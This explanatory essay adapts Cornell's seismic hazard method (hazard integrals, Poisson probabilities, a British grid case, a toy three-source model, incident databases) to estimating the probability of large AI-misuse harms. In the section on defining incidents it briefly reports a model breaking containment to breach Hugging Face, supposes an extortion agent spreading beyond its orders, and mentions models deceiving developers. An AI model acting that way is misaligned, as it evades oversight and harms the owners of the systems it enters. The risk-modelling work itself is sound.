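# Exceedance probabilities for AI misuse: Cornell's seismic hazard method where incident rates are unknown

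## How seismic hazard analysis computes the chance of exceeding a level of shaking

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis calculates how often, on average, earthquakes will shake a particular place harder than a chosen level. Its main result is a curve. The horizontal axis gives the level of shaking, and the vertical axis gives the average number of times per year that shaking there exceeds that level. Seismologists call this a hazard curve; the more general name, which also suits other dangers, is an exceedance curve. The civil engineer C. Allin Cornell set out the method in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis* (1968), and engineers use its results to decide how much shaking a structure must withstand. The U.S. Geological Survey runs the calculation for the whole United States, and the results go into building codes (Baker, 2015, *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*).

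The same arithmetic applies to any danger that comes as separate events of unequal size from several sources. The deliberate misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) looks, at least at first sight, like such a danger. One event might be a gang using a language model to help it break into a hospital's computers, and another might be a lone attacker looking for help with a poison. A government or an AI company may want to know the chance that some such event will kill more than a thousand people, or cost more than a billion dollars, within five years. Some kinds of misuse have few recorded incidents and others have none. Cornell's method is a natural candidate because he designed it for places whose own earthquake records are too short to answer this sort of question directly.

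### Why a site's own record will not do

Extra strength costs money and so does earthquake damage, so a designer needs to know how quickly the risk falls as a structure gets stronger. Cornell therefore wanted the whole curve of risk against shaking intensity, but seismologists of the time tended to supply a single figure, such as the "maximum credible" intensity. They seldom defined it in numbers, and Cornell thought they probably set it more cautiously for more important projects, which would mix the engineer's decision into the scientist's estimate.

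For floods, engineers often get such a curve by measuring the river for a long time. Baker points out that doing the same for earthquakes would require observing one site for thousands of years. Suppose a designer cares about shaking that occurs once in 500 years on average. About nine in ten 50-year instrument records from the site would contain no shaking that strong.

Baker objects to designing for the worst case because nobody can identify it. Where earthquakes can start anywhere in a region, the worst case is the largest conceivable earthquake directly under the building, however improbable, and even that earthquake could shake the ground harder than expected. In practice the analyst picks a "reasonably large" earthquake, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Engineers have tacitly acknowledged this by changing the meaning of MCE from "Maximum Credible Earthquake" to "Maximum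 Considered Earthquake".

Cornell's solution was to estimate separately how often earthquakes of different sizes occur and how shaking fades with distance. A site may have only fifty years of measurements, but the faults around it may have centuries of recorded earthquakes, and measurements from other regions can show how shaking fades. Scawthorn (2008), in *History of Seismic Risk Analysis*, traces this approach to Kawasumi, who combined earthquake sizes, frequencies and fading with distance into a map of Japan in 1951, and to an obscure report by Housner a year later. Luis Esteva in Mexico independently reached several of Cornell's results. According to Scawthorn, the 1968 paper stood out because it gave a clear procedure that anyone could reproduce for any number of faults.

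### From sources to the hazard integral

The analyst first lists every source that could shake the site. A source is a class of events with one rate and one distribution of sizes. Cornell modeled a known fault as a line, a distant cluster of earthquakes as a point, and ground where earthquakes occur but nobody has found the faults as an area.

The analyst then assigns each source an activity rate, the average number of earthquakes per year above a stated minimum size. Small earthquakes are so common that the rate is meaningless without that minimum. The rate usually comes from past earthquakes, though for a fault with no recorded earthquakes Cornell used the rate of a geologically similar one. Baker recalculated one example with minimum magnitudes of 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. The results changed dramatically for weak shaking but barely changed for very strong shaking, which small earthquakes almost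 never cause.

Next comes the mix of small and large events. In the early 1940s the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found a regularity that holds in most regions:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

Here N(m) is the number of earthquakes per year with magnitude above m, a reflects how active the region is, and b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. b is typically near 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude. Among earthquakes above a minimum magnitude m₀, the fraction above m is 10^(−b(m − m₀)). Because a fault has a finite size, analysts usually cut the law off at some maximum magnitude. In Baker's example, with b equal to 1 and magnitudes running from 5 to 8, about 44% of the earthquakes fall between magnitudes 5 and 5.25, and fewer than 1% reach magnitude 7.

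The analyst calculates the probabilities of different distances mostly from geometry. If earthquakes are equally likely anywhere within 100 km of the site, the chance that the next one starts within r km is the ratio of two circles' areas, r²/10,000, or 1% for 10 km. For a fault, the analyst uses lengths along a line instead of areas.

The analyst must then turn an earthquake of known magnitude and distance into shaking at the site. Cornell used the relation

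I = c₁ + c₂M − c₃ ln R

in which I is the shaking on the Modified Mercalli scale (a scale of felt effects and damage that runs up to 12), M is the magnitude, R is the distance in kilometres from the point underground where the earthquake starts, and the three c's are constants fitted to past earthquakes.

What remains is to add everything up. In modern notation the sum is the hazard integral:

λ(Y > y) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(Y > y | m, r) fᵢ(m) gᵢ(r) dr dm

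The symbols have these meanings:

- Y is the shaking at the site and y is the threshold of interest.
- λ(Y > y) is the exceedance rate, the average number of times per year that shaking passes y.
- The index i runs over the sources, and νᵢ is the activity rate of source i.
- fᵢ(m) and gᵢ(r) are probability densities: they give the relative likelihood of each magnitude m and each distance r for an earthquake from source i.
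- P(Y > y | m, r) is the probability that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r shakes the site harder than y.

The double integral averages that last probability over every magnitude and distance the source can produce, which gives the chance that a random earthquake from the source produces shaking above the threshold. Multiplying this chance by νᵢ gives the source's yearly rate of exceedances, and adding the rates from all the sources gives the total. Because the formula uses separate densities for magnitude and distance, it also assumes that the two are independent, so large earthquakes are no more concentrated at one end of the fault than small ones.

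In Cornell's 1968 version, the probability inside the integral was always 0 or 1, because his relation gave exactly one value of shaking for each magnitude and distance. In real earthquakes, shaking varies widely even at the same magnitude and similar distances. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 km from the fault recorded shaking from 0.15 g to more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. McGuire (1976), in *FORTRAN Computer Program for Seismic Risk Analysis*, let the shaking vary around its predicted value along a bell curve, using the logarithm of the shaking for accelerations. Many seismologists now call this the Cornell–McGuire method.

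Including scatter raises the calculated hazard. Moderate earthquakes far outnumber great ones, so more events exceed a high threshold by shaking harder than predicted than fall below it by shaking less. *A Probabilistic Estimate of Maximum Acceleration in Rock in the Contiguous United States* (Algermissen and Perkins, 1976) presented the first national map to use Cornell's approach. The map used a correct integral but left out scatter, and Algermissen and Perkins estimated that including a typical amount would have raised the accelerations by about 25%. Bommer and Abrahamson concluded in 2006 that neglected or understated scatter was the main reason studies from the 1970s and 1980s gave lower hazards than later ones, although some critics hold that the modern treatment of scatter is the mistaken one.

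Baker uses a two-fault example to show how the sources combine. Fault A produces only magnitude 6.5 earthquakes, 10 km from the site, at a rate of 0.01 per year. Fault B produces only magnitude 7.5 earthquakes, 20 km away, at 0.002 per year. An earthquake on A has a 4.3% chance of shaking the site above 1 g, and one on B has a 15.8% chance.

| Shaking at the site | Fault A, per year | Fault B, per year | Both, per year |
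|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.38 g | 0.00500 | 0.00152 | 0.00652 |
| Above 1 g | 0.00043 | 0.00032 | 0.00075 |

Fault A accounts for 77% of the exceedances of the lower threshold and 58% of those of the higher one. Beyond about 1.5 g, fault B contributes more than fault A, even though it produces only a fifth as many earthquakes. An analyst who left out fault B would get a hazard curve that is nearly right at low levels of shaking but far too low at high levels.

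The calculation is now the easy part. McGuire published his program because he believed that the effort in such studies should go into examining the assumptions about earthquakes. Fifty years after Cornell's paper, his widow, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, wrote in *Quantitative Seismic Risk Analysis* (2018) that the basic framework had not changed. She had taken a similar approach to the heat-shield tiles of the space shuttle. After 68 flights, the shuttle had lost two tiles, but no mission had been lost because of tile failure, and an aerospace firm concluded that the risk was very small. Paté-Cornell and a colleague broke the accident into stages, from a tile coming loose to the failure of critical systems under the skin, and estimated about one lost mission per thousand flights. Breaking the accident into stages helped because engineers could test or measure many of them.

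### Cornell's Turkish site

Cornell's own worked case was a site in Turkey. An earlier study had compiled earthquakes in the region over 1,953 years and fitted the Gutenberg–Richter law to them:

log₁₀ n(m) = 5.51 − 0.644m

Here n(m) counts earthquakes over the whole record, not per year. The formula gives about 195 earthquakes above magnitude 5, 44 above magnitude 6 and 10 above magnitude 7. Cornell assumed that they all occurred along the region's major 650 km fault system. Dividing 195 by 1,953 years gives an activity rate of about one earthquake above magnitude 5 per decade, or about 0.00015 per year for each kilometre of fault.

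The fault in his example passes 40 km from the site at the surface and lies 20 km deep, so the closest possible earthquake starts about 45 km away. For the shaking he took constants fitted to Californian data:

I = 8.16 + 1.45M − 2.46 ln R

With these numbers, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake at the nearest point of the fault produces intensity 8 at the site. At 100 km it takes magnitude 7.7. Cornell averaged over all positions along the fault and all magnitudes, multiplied by the activity rate, and arrived at a one-line answer:

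i ≈ 0.98 ln(6.9T)

T is the return period, the average number of years between exceedances, and equals one divided by the annual exceedance rate. The 0.98 comes from the slope of the Gutenberg–Richter law and the effect of magnitude on shaking. The 6.9 combines the activity rate, the geometry and the remaining constants. Solving for T gives about 183 years for intensity 7, 509 years for intensity 8 and 1,411 years for intensity 9. Since the fault produces an earthquake above magnitude 5 every ten years, about one in fifty of these earthquakes shakes the site to intensity 8 or more. The formula holds only above intensity 6.08, the shaking from a magnitude 5 earthquake at the nearest point on the fault, so it applies only to return periods longer than about 72 years.

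This calculation uses no measurements of shaking at the site. It takes the earthquake rate from the region's history and the way shaking weakens with distance from data on another continent. The method's strength is that it can work without site measurements, but its results are only as good as the borrowed inputs. Cornell admitted that data on the largest earthquakes were too sparse to confirm any assumed distribution.

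Intensity grows with the logarithm of the return period T, so doubling T adds 0.98 × ln 2, or about 0.7, to the intensity. A designer can therefore halve the risk by designing for 0.7 of a unit more. If the true activity rate of the fault were double Cornell's figure, the intensity with any given return period would also rise by only 0.7. Algermissen and Perkins found that accelerations on their national map also rose less than proportionally with the earthquake rate. Doubling the rate raised them by about a third, and a tenfold difference in rate corresponded to a factor of only 2.7.

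They attributed the insensitivity entirely to their decision to fix the probability and map the shaking. If an analyst instead fixes the threshold and calculates the probability, errors in the activity rate carry through to the result. At the Turkish site, doubling the rate cuts the return period of intensity 8 from 509 years to about 254, and a tenfold error in the rate makes the return period wrong by a factor of ten. In questions about AI misuse, the threshold is usually fixed (a thousand deaths, say) and the probability is unknown, so the answers are similarly sensitive to the rate.

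### From a yearly rate to a probability

An exceedance rate is an average, but most decisions depend on the probability of an exceedance within a fixed future period. Seismologists nearly always convert the rate into this probability by assuming a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate.

To see what follows, take an exceedance rate λ and a window of t years, and cut the window into k short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λt/k of containing an exceedance. Because the slices are independent, the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − λt/k)^k, and as the slices get shorter this approaches e^(−λt). The chance of at least one exceedance is whatever remains:

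P = 1 − e^(−λt)

If earthquakes above the minimum size follow a Poisson process with rate ν, and each independently has probability p of causing shaking above the threshold, then the exceedances follow a Poisson process with rate pν. Independent Poisson processes also combine into a Poisson process, so Cornell could add the rates from different faults and use the same formula for the total.

The standard level on the 1976 national map was the shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Setting 0.10 = 1 − e^(−50λ) gives λ = −ln(0.9)/50, or 0.0021 per year, which is an average of once every 475 years. The engineering term "475-year earthquake" comes from this calculation. At Cornell's Turkish site, the shaking exceeded at this rate has an intensity of about 7.9.

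When the window equals the return period, λt is 1, so a 475-year event has a probability of 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, of occurring at least once in any 475 years. Algermissen and Perkins preferred to state a probability and a window rather than a return period, because many people take a return period of R years to mean that nothing will happen for R years.

When λt is below about 0.1, the probability is nearly equal to λt, so the 475-year event has about a 1% chance of occurring in five years. Five years is a short window in seismology. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis at Regional and National Scales* (2020), a review of national models, reports that the most common forecasting windows are 30 years or longer.

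Baker writes that the Poisson assumption is popular because it keeps the mathematics simple, appears to fit most observations, and rarely gives a result much different from that of more complicated models. Cornell knew it was not strictly true, since aftershocks cluster and a fault that has just released its strain should be less likely to break again soon. He kept it because the data on large earthquakes did not clearly contradict it, and because many regions had too little data to estimate anything beyond an average rate. Seismologists handle uncertainty about the average rate separately, by running the calculation with several alternative inputs and weighting the results, a method called a logic tree.

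### Exceedance probability and expected harm

Cornell used the word "risk" in his title, but he calculated what is now called hazard, the chance of shaking regardless of what stands on the ground. Scawthorn defines seismic risk as the average loss, or the probability of a loss. Calculating it also requires the value of what is exposed and how badly a given level of shaking would damage it. With these inputs, the analyst can use the same sum for deaths or dollars instead of shaking. The threshold y becomes a level of harm, and the curve gives the yearly rate of events that exceed it.

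The two halves of Scawthorn's definition can lead to different comparisons of the same sources. Suppose one source causes a loss of 1 billion dollars once a century on average, and another causes a loss of 10 million dollars every year. The expected harm, which is the rate multiplied by the loss, is 10 million dollars a year for both, or 50 million over five years. But the first source has a probability of 1 − e^(−0.05), just under 5%, of causing a billion-dollar loss in those five years, while the second has no chance of causing one.

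Which source looks worse depends on the threshold. The second source is certain to exceed 5 million dollars within the window, and the first probably won't. At 500 million dollars, the first is more likely to exceed the threshold. The exceedance curve plots exceedance rate against size of loss, so it shows the rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the expected annual harm. A tall, narrow curve and a low, long one can enclose the same area, so the curve can't be recovered from the expected annual harm alone.

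An insurer with many independent policies can often work mainly with the average, since quiet years in one place offset losses in another. For a hospital system or a small country that a single event could ruin, the chance of crossing the threshold matters more than the average. But the exceedance probability counts only single events, so it can miss accumulated damage. Twelve attacks costing 100 million dollars each would do 1.2 billion dollars of damage without any passing a billion-dollar threshold. Cornell's formula for the number of exceedances can address this if the analyst lowers the threshold and calculates the chance of several events in the window. He recommended the formula for structures that a succession of moderate earthquakes could wear down.

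## Dividing AI misuse into sources, event sizes and harms

Cornell's sum isn't specific to earthquakes, and analysts have since adapted it to tsunamis and volcanoes. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (Todowede, 2026) adapts it to the British power grid. The grid is more like AI misuse than a geological fault is, because people built it and intervene during an event.

### The method on a power grid

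Britain's grid runs at a frequency of 50 Hz. When a large power station or an undersea cable fails, supply falls short of demand, and the frequency drops until reserves respond. At 48.8 Hz, relays begin to disconnect customers. They did so on 9 August 2019, when a wind farm and a gas-fired plant failed within two seconds of each other and about a million customers lost power. Todowede, who works for the grid's operator, calculated how many times a year the frequency would be expected to fall below 48.8 Hz and other thresholds.

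The calculation has 51 sources, nearly all of them individual power stations, wind farms or cables to other countries. The size of an event is the number of megawatts lost. An equation for the drop in grid frequency replaces the shaking relation. The drop depends on the size of the loss and on the grid's demand, reserves on call and inertia (the energy stored in spinning machinery) at that moment.

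Most of the data came from ordinary operation. When a station fails, the grid loses whatever the station was generating, and meters record that output every half hour. About 70,000 readings for a typical large station therefore show how big its failures could be, even if it has hardly ever failed. Another 71,476 half-hourly records describe the state of the grid. Only the failure rates had to come from incident reports, which covered about four years. Todowede calibrated the frequency equation by replaying 283 of those incidents.

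The calculated rate of falls below 49.2 Hz was 0.21 per year, against 0.14 in the operator's official report, which uses a different method. For 48.8 Hz, the rates were 0.020 and 0.039. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with the record, which is mixed. The frequency fell below 49.2 Hz only once from 2014 to 2026, and one event is hardly enough to contradict either rate. It fell below 49.5 Hz twice in those twelve years, or 0.17 times per year, while the calculated rate is 2.26, more than thirteen times higher. Todowede suggests that the model may be too conservative, that the grid has changed, or that the two figures count events differently.

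The equation also underestimated the frequency drop in the 2019 blackout. Its two versions predicted drops of 0.64 and 0.41 Hz, while the actual drop was 1.2 Hz. Both versions assume one sudden loss, but the blackout unfolded in stages.

### Translating the terms

| Part of the calculation | Earthquakes | Power grid | AI misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Fault or zone | Power station or cable | Type of actor pursuing a type of harm |
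| Activity rate | Earthquakes per year | Failures per year | Misuse incidents per year above a minimum size |
| Event size | Magnitude | Megawatts lost | Scale of the attack |
| Local conditions | Distance from the site | Inertia, demand and reserves | Defences of the target |
| Link to the effect | Shaking relation | Frequency equation | Path from attack to harm through safeguards and defences |
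| Data for the link | Thousands of recordings | 283 replayed failures | Nothing comparable |

A source has to specify both an actor and a harm. The same government may spy every week but sabotage once a decade. Criminals who want a ransom have a reason to stop when the victim pays, while saboteurs do not. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide misuse more finely, by actor, target and method of attack, but model only the most relevant combinations because there are too many to cover them all.

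The scale of an attack has no common unit like magnitude. For extortion it might be the number of computers disabled, and for a biological attack the number of people exposed. This does no damage to the sum, since each source can have its own scale as long as all of them end in the same unit of harm. The hazard integral for misuse then looks like this:

λ(H > h) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(H > h | s, q) fᵢ(s, q) dq ds

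H is the harm from one event, h is the harm threshold, s is the scale of the attack and q is the strength of the defences it meets. As before, νᵢ is the activity rate of source i. The density fᵢ(s, q) gives the relative likelihood of each combination of scale and defences.

Cornell could use separate densities for magnitude and distance because earthquakes, unlike attackers, do not choose their targets. The British grid has low inertia less than 25% of the time, but those periods account for over 60% of the calculated rate of frequency falls below 49.2 Hz. Power station failures are not timed to coincide with low inertia, but a saboteur could wait for such a period and would then have at least 2.4 times the average chance of pushing the frequency below that threshold. Scale and defences therefore need a joint density, and its shape depends on what attackers know.

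An AI model's refusal to help an attacker can enter this formula in two places. Refusals belong in P with the other barriers if the activity rate includes every attempt, but they have already lowered the rate if it includes only attacks that people go on to launch. Including them in both places would understate the hazard. Todowede had to avoid the same double counting with a fast reserve service that could enter the grid model in two places.

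An attack usually has to succeed at several steps before it causes harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Where attackers have alternatives, only one needs to work. If a deceptive email gets them into a network 20% of the time and an unpatched software flaw does so 10% of the time, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%.

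The hard part of the calculation is getting the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explains why tests of AI models do not supply them. Developers design those tests to be repeatable and comparable, often in simplified settings. A risk model has to account for how defenders adapt and targets differ, so analysts often ask experts for estimates instead.

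The other option is to borrow data from elsewhere. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a framework for pricing AI services, treats this as the only way to estimate how strongly extreme AI losses tend to hit many customers at once, and suggests using data on cloud outages and software supply-chain incidents. Cornell also borrowed data when he applied Californian shaking measurements to a site in Turkey, but seismic waves fade with distance in both places. Cloud outages are a poorer substitute for attacks because they usually aren't caused by someone looking for the weakest point.

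Murray and colleagues have published a method for AI risk that is close to Cornell's. They multiply the number of actors by the attempts each makes per year to get an activity rate, then multiply that rate by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Repeated random sampling carries the uncertainty in each factor through to the result. They aim to estimate the probability that total cyber damage in a year will exceed a given sum, whereas an exceedance rate counts single events. Other models of misuse, including the companion study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), mainly give expected harm.

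### What counts as one misuse incident

A misuse incident is an event in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Anterola and colleagues define misuse in nearly the same way, as an AI system assisting a human actor in causing harm. Intent is a standard part of this kind of analysis. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes threat modeling as the branch of risk modeling that usually assumes an adversary who means to do harm.

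Some recent incidents are not misuse under the definition because they involved no malicious user. In July 2026, news emerged that an OpenAI model had broken out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios reported in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). It was one of several incidents that year in which models entered real systems during tests. A company whose systems a model has entered may see little difference between such an incident and misuse.

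An analyst who cares about all harm from AI should treat accidental intrusions and extortion as separate sources. The rate of accidental intrusions depends on how many tests developers run and how well they isolate them, while the rate of extortion depends on what criminals can earn. A year of careless testing would therefore reveal almost nothing about how often criminals extort people.

Suppose instead that a criminal tells an AI agent to extort money from one company, and the agent spreads to a thousand others without being told to. This is misuse, because a person set out to cause harm. But that person's plan explains little of the event's size. If such cases became common, the size distribution for extortion would depend partly on how AI models behave and could change with each new release.

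A fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email also meets the definition, even if the fraud would have gone ahead anyway. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, the activity rate of "AI misuse" could climb toward the rate of all cybercrime without any additional harm. Anterola and colleagues avoid this by estimating harm with and without AI and taking the difference, the uplift. The same subtraction works for exceedance rates. If extortion with AI passes the threshold 0.02 times a year and would have passed it 0.015 times without AI, the uplift is 0.005 a year. However, the rate without AI becomes harder to observe as AI spreads. Jackson and colleagues also report that the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI was involved.

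The analyst must also decide where one event ends and the next begins. If a gang uses the same program against 200 firms and costs each of them 6 million dollars, that could count as one event of 1.2 billion dollars or 200 events of 6 million. The choice can matter legally. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk partly by a billion dollars of damage, and Anterola and colleagues note that this means damage from a single incident, not a year's total. Todowede merged all dips in frequency within 60 seconds of each other. For misuse, a sensible rule would count attacks by the same people with the same tool in one campaign as a single event, though investigators may need months to identify the attackers.

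### Five premises and a model with three sources

With these definitions in place, the calculation gives a correct exceedance probability if five premises hold:

1. The sources do not overlap, so each event belongs to exactly one of them.
2. The list of sources is complete.
3. Each source has a definable rate.
4. Each source has a known size distribution, converted from the scale of attacks into harm.
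5. Events are independent of one another, and the analyst knows the rates across the whole window.

A small model with fictitious numbers helps show how much a failure of each premise would matter. The harm threshold is a loss of $1 billion in one event, and the window is five years.

Source A is criminal extortion. It produces 20 events a year that cost more than 10 million dollars, and one in a thousand of them passes a billion, so its exceedance rate is 0.02 per year. Source B is state-backed sabotage. It produces 0.8 events a year above the same minimum, and one in a hundred passes a billion, which gives 0.008 per year. Source C is biological attack. The rate at which it causes losses above a billion dollars is unknown, so call it c. The probability of at least one such loss from any source is

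P = 1 − e^(−5(0.02 + 0.008 + c))

| Rate of source C, per year | Five-year probability from C alone | Five-year probability from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.05% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 47% |

Another way to get the last column is to multiply together each source's chance of producing no such event and subtract the product from 1. *Waveform-Based Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis Using Ground-Motion Generative Models* (2025) uses this formula because it also works for sources that do not follow a Poisson process.

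The rate of source C, c, varies by a factor of a thousand in the table, but nearly all of its effect on the total comes from values above 0.01. Showing that c is below 0.01 would be enough to place the total between 13% and 17%, even without knowing whether biological attacks of this size occur once a century or once in ten thousand years. The total is much less certain at a higher threshold of harm, which extortion and sabotage cannot reach. Only source C remains there, and if its exceedance rate spans the same range, the total could be anywhere from 0.05% to 39%.

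### When sources overlap

If state-backed hackers encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom, the event fits both source A and source B, and an analyst who estimated the two rates from different databases may have counted it twice. Suppose that half of B's rate, 0.004 per year, is already in A. The true total without source C is then 0.024 instead of 0.028, and the five-year probability is 11% instead of 13%. Double counting can add no more than the smaller source's rate, so even if every event in B were also in A, the five-year probability would be 9.5%.

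A fixed rule removes the overlap. The analyst might sort events first by who gave the orders and then by what they wanted, so the ransom demand by state-backed hackers would go to source B. Cases in which nobody can identify the attackers would need their own source.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this sorting as part of a larger problem. Standard probability theory requires events that are disjoint and describable, and other fields had to build institutions before they could meet that requirement. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabularies, tests and reporting systems needed to count drug side effects. AI risk is at an earlier stage. According to Jackson and colleagues, the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of potential and observed risks, has many overlapping entries. Adding up expert estimates for overlapping categories would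 count some events more than once.

Other events belong to two sources because both act together. Hardly any single failure can push the British grid's frequency down to 48.8 Hz. Todowede therefore added 30 pairs of failures as separate sources, and at that threshold the five largest pairs together contributed more than any individual station or cable. A list of single failures would have had no overlaps but would have missed much of the danger. An equivalent in AI misuse might be sabotage of hospital computers during a deliberately started epidemic. The three-source model includes each attack but not the combination, which could do more harm than the two attacks would separately.

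### When the list is incomplete

Overlap between sources makes the calculated probability too high by a limited amount, but the calculation sets no limit on how far a missing source can make it too low.

Seismologists have some protection against missing a source. An earthquake on an undiscovered fault still shows up on instruments, so Cornell could assign it to an area instead of a fault. Todowede used two catch-all sources for failures that did not match any listed plant, one of them with a rate of 47.7 per year. Both methods work because somebody recorded the events, whereas a catch-all source for new kinds of AI misuse would need a rate for events that nobody has seen.

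A more systematic search can at least lengthen the list. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from a method used in the nuclear and space industries, in which engineers trace how the failure of each component could spread. Nobody can yet take a neural network apart in that way, so the paper's framework, PRA for AI, divides the search by aspects of the AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (roughly, what its tools and access allow it to do) and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors work forward from these aspects to possible harms and backward from harms to the aspects that would enable them.

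They then place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, because there are too few records to support exact figures. Murray and colleagues give a suggested formula for likelihood, which multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows.

The framework should help assessors look beyond the attacks that everyone already talks about, but Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming". The framework also starts from the AI system, whereas a misuse rate depends on actors, and two groups may use the same capability at very different rates. Wide bands can also be too coarse. In the three-source model, a band from 0.01 to 0.1 for source C covers totals from 17% to 47%. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that some risks are unforeseeable and recommend leaving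 an ample margin for them.

Murray and colleagues choose scenarios that represent a large enough part of the total risk. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suspected that many such risk models give only a lower bound on that total. A lower bound can show that the risk is already too large, and the model behind it can help compare defences, but it can't show that the risk is acceptably small, as a developer seeking permission to release an AI model would need to do.

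### "Dark Speculation"

Carpenter and colleagues propose to fill in the list by deliberately inventing catastrophes. They want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. They sort possible events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Events can move only toward the observed group. People would eventually observe all of them, but too late for the knowledge to be useful, so the aim is to imagine more of them before they happen.

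This is modeled on an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. The government sent insurers a description of a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, including the date and hour, the amount of explosive, the radioactive material in the car and the wind direction, and asked them to estimate their losses. In the AI version, one team writes a similarly detailed scenario. Insurance underwriters outside the team estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the loss if it happens. The organizers add these figures to the running estimate, publish the scenario and the result, and repeat the process.

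The running estimate has a simple core:

R = λ_O ξ_O + λ_I ξ_I

The subscripts O and I stand for observed and imagined events, λ is a yearly rate and ξ is the average loss per event. For observed events, λ is the number of events divided by the years of observation. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both λ and ξ. R is an expected yearly loss. To turn it into an exceedance rate, the analyst would replace ξ with the underwriters' probability that the loss passes the threshold. This would give the hazard integral with imagined sources added to the observed ones.

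Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who does not speculate and accounts for imagined events only with probability π. That analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λ_I ξ_I. If imagined events have a rate of 0.01 per year and an average loss of 5 billion dollars, and π is one half, the shortfall is 25 million dollars a year. But this shortfall is measured against the speculators' own estimate rather than the true value. If the underwriters had put the rate ten times too high, the formula would still count the difference as an error by the analyst who did not speculate.

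The estimate therefore depends on the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues keep them separate from the writers so that they can treat a vivid story skeptically and give it a very low rate. They also find that if the underwriters are as alarmed as the writers, speculation can push the estimate over a regulatory limit without good reason. Their argument is mathematical, and they illustrate it with an imagined nerve-agent attack on the New York subway. They have no underwriters' estimates for AI stories that would show whether skepticism or alarm is more realistic.

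A story as specific as a bomb at one street corner at eleven on a Tuesday morning overlaps with hardly any other, so it satisfies the premise that sources be separate. But that detail also makes its probability close to zero, and a thousand such stories would cover only a small fraction of the ways to attack a city. Broad classes such as "radiological attack" cover more of them, but the classes begin to overlap and their probabilities are harder to estimate. Someone has to generalize from the story to the class, and the estimate can change a great deal at that step.

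Writing more stories cannot cover events that nobody imagines. Carpenter and colleagues leave these events out of the estimate and warn that a team that speculates diligently may come to underrate them. Writers may also keep returning to dramatic or familiar events, and a run of stories with nothing new could mean that the list is nearly complete or only that the writers have run out of ideas. In the three-source model with source C at the bottom of its range, the missing sources would change the five-year probability by less than one percentage point only if together they caused a billion-dollar loss less than once in about 430 years.

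## Estimating a rate from few incidents or none

The three-source model assumed activity rates of 20 costly extortion events and 0.8 acts of sabotage a year. In practice, an analyst has to estimate such rates, and the obvious starting point is a list of past incidents. Seismologists have earthquake catalogues for this. AI has several public incident databases, but two of the best known differ more than tenfold in number of entries.

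### What the incident databases count

Volunteers submit entries to the AI Incident Database (AIID), mostly as news articles, and human editors review them. The database's numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically. Software groups news articles about the same event and uses a language model to determine whether the event qualifies. The monitor contained about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026.

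The difference comes partly from definitions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the AIID accepts any alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. The OECD uses "incident" only for events that led to harm, and separately lists events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards. When Mengesha and colleagues counted in mid-2026, hazards made up more than a third of the OECD's entries. Some hazards are only public statements. In September 2026 they included a warning from China's minister of state security about foreign spies, and a television interview in which the head of Anthropic said that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet. The OECD describes the site as a "media discourse monitor".

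Both databases include incidents that are not misuse. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, reviewed 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar database and classified 198 of them, about 40%, as malicious use. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is automatic and uses a broader definition. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case, so 198 is not a count of confirmed harms.

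Laws use narrower definitions, which also differ from one another. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The European Union's AI Act covers only harm that has occurred. California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which an AI model deceives its developer and raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. Near misses may be the only events observed for a rare kind of attack, so the definition can determine whether an analyst starts with a few events or none. Aviation and other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

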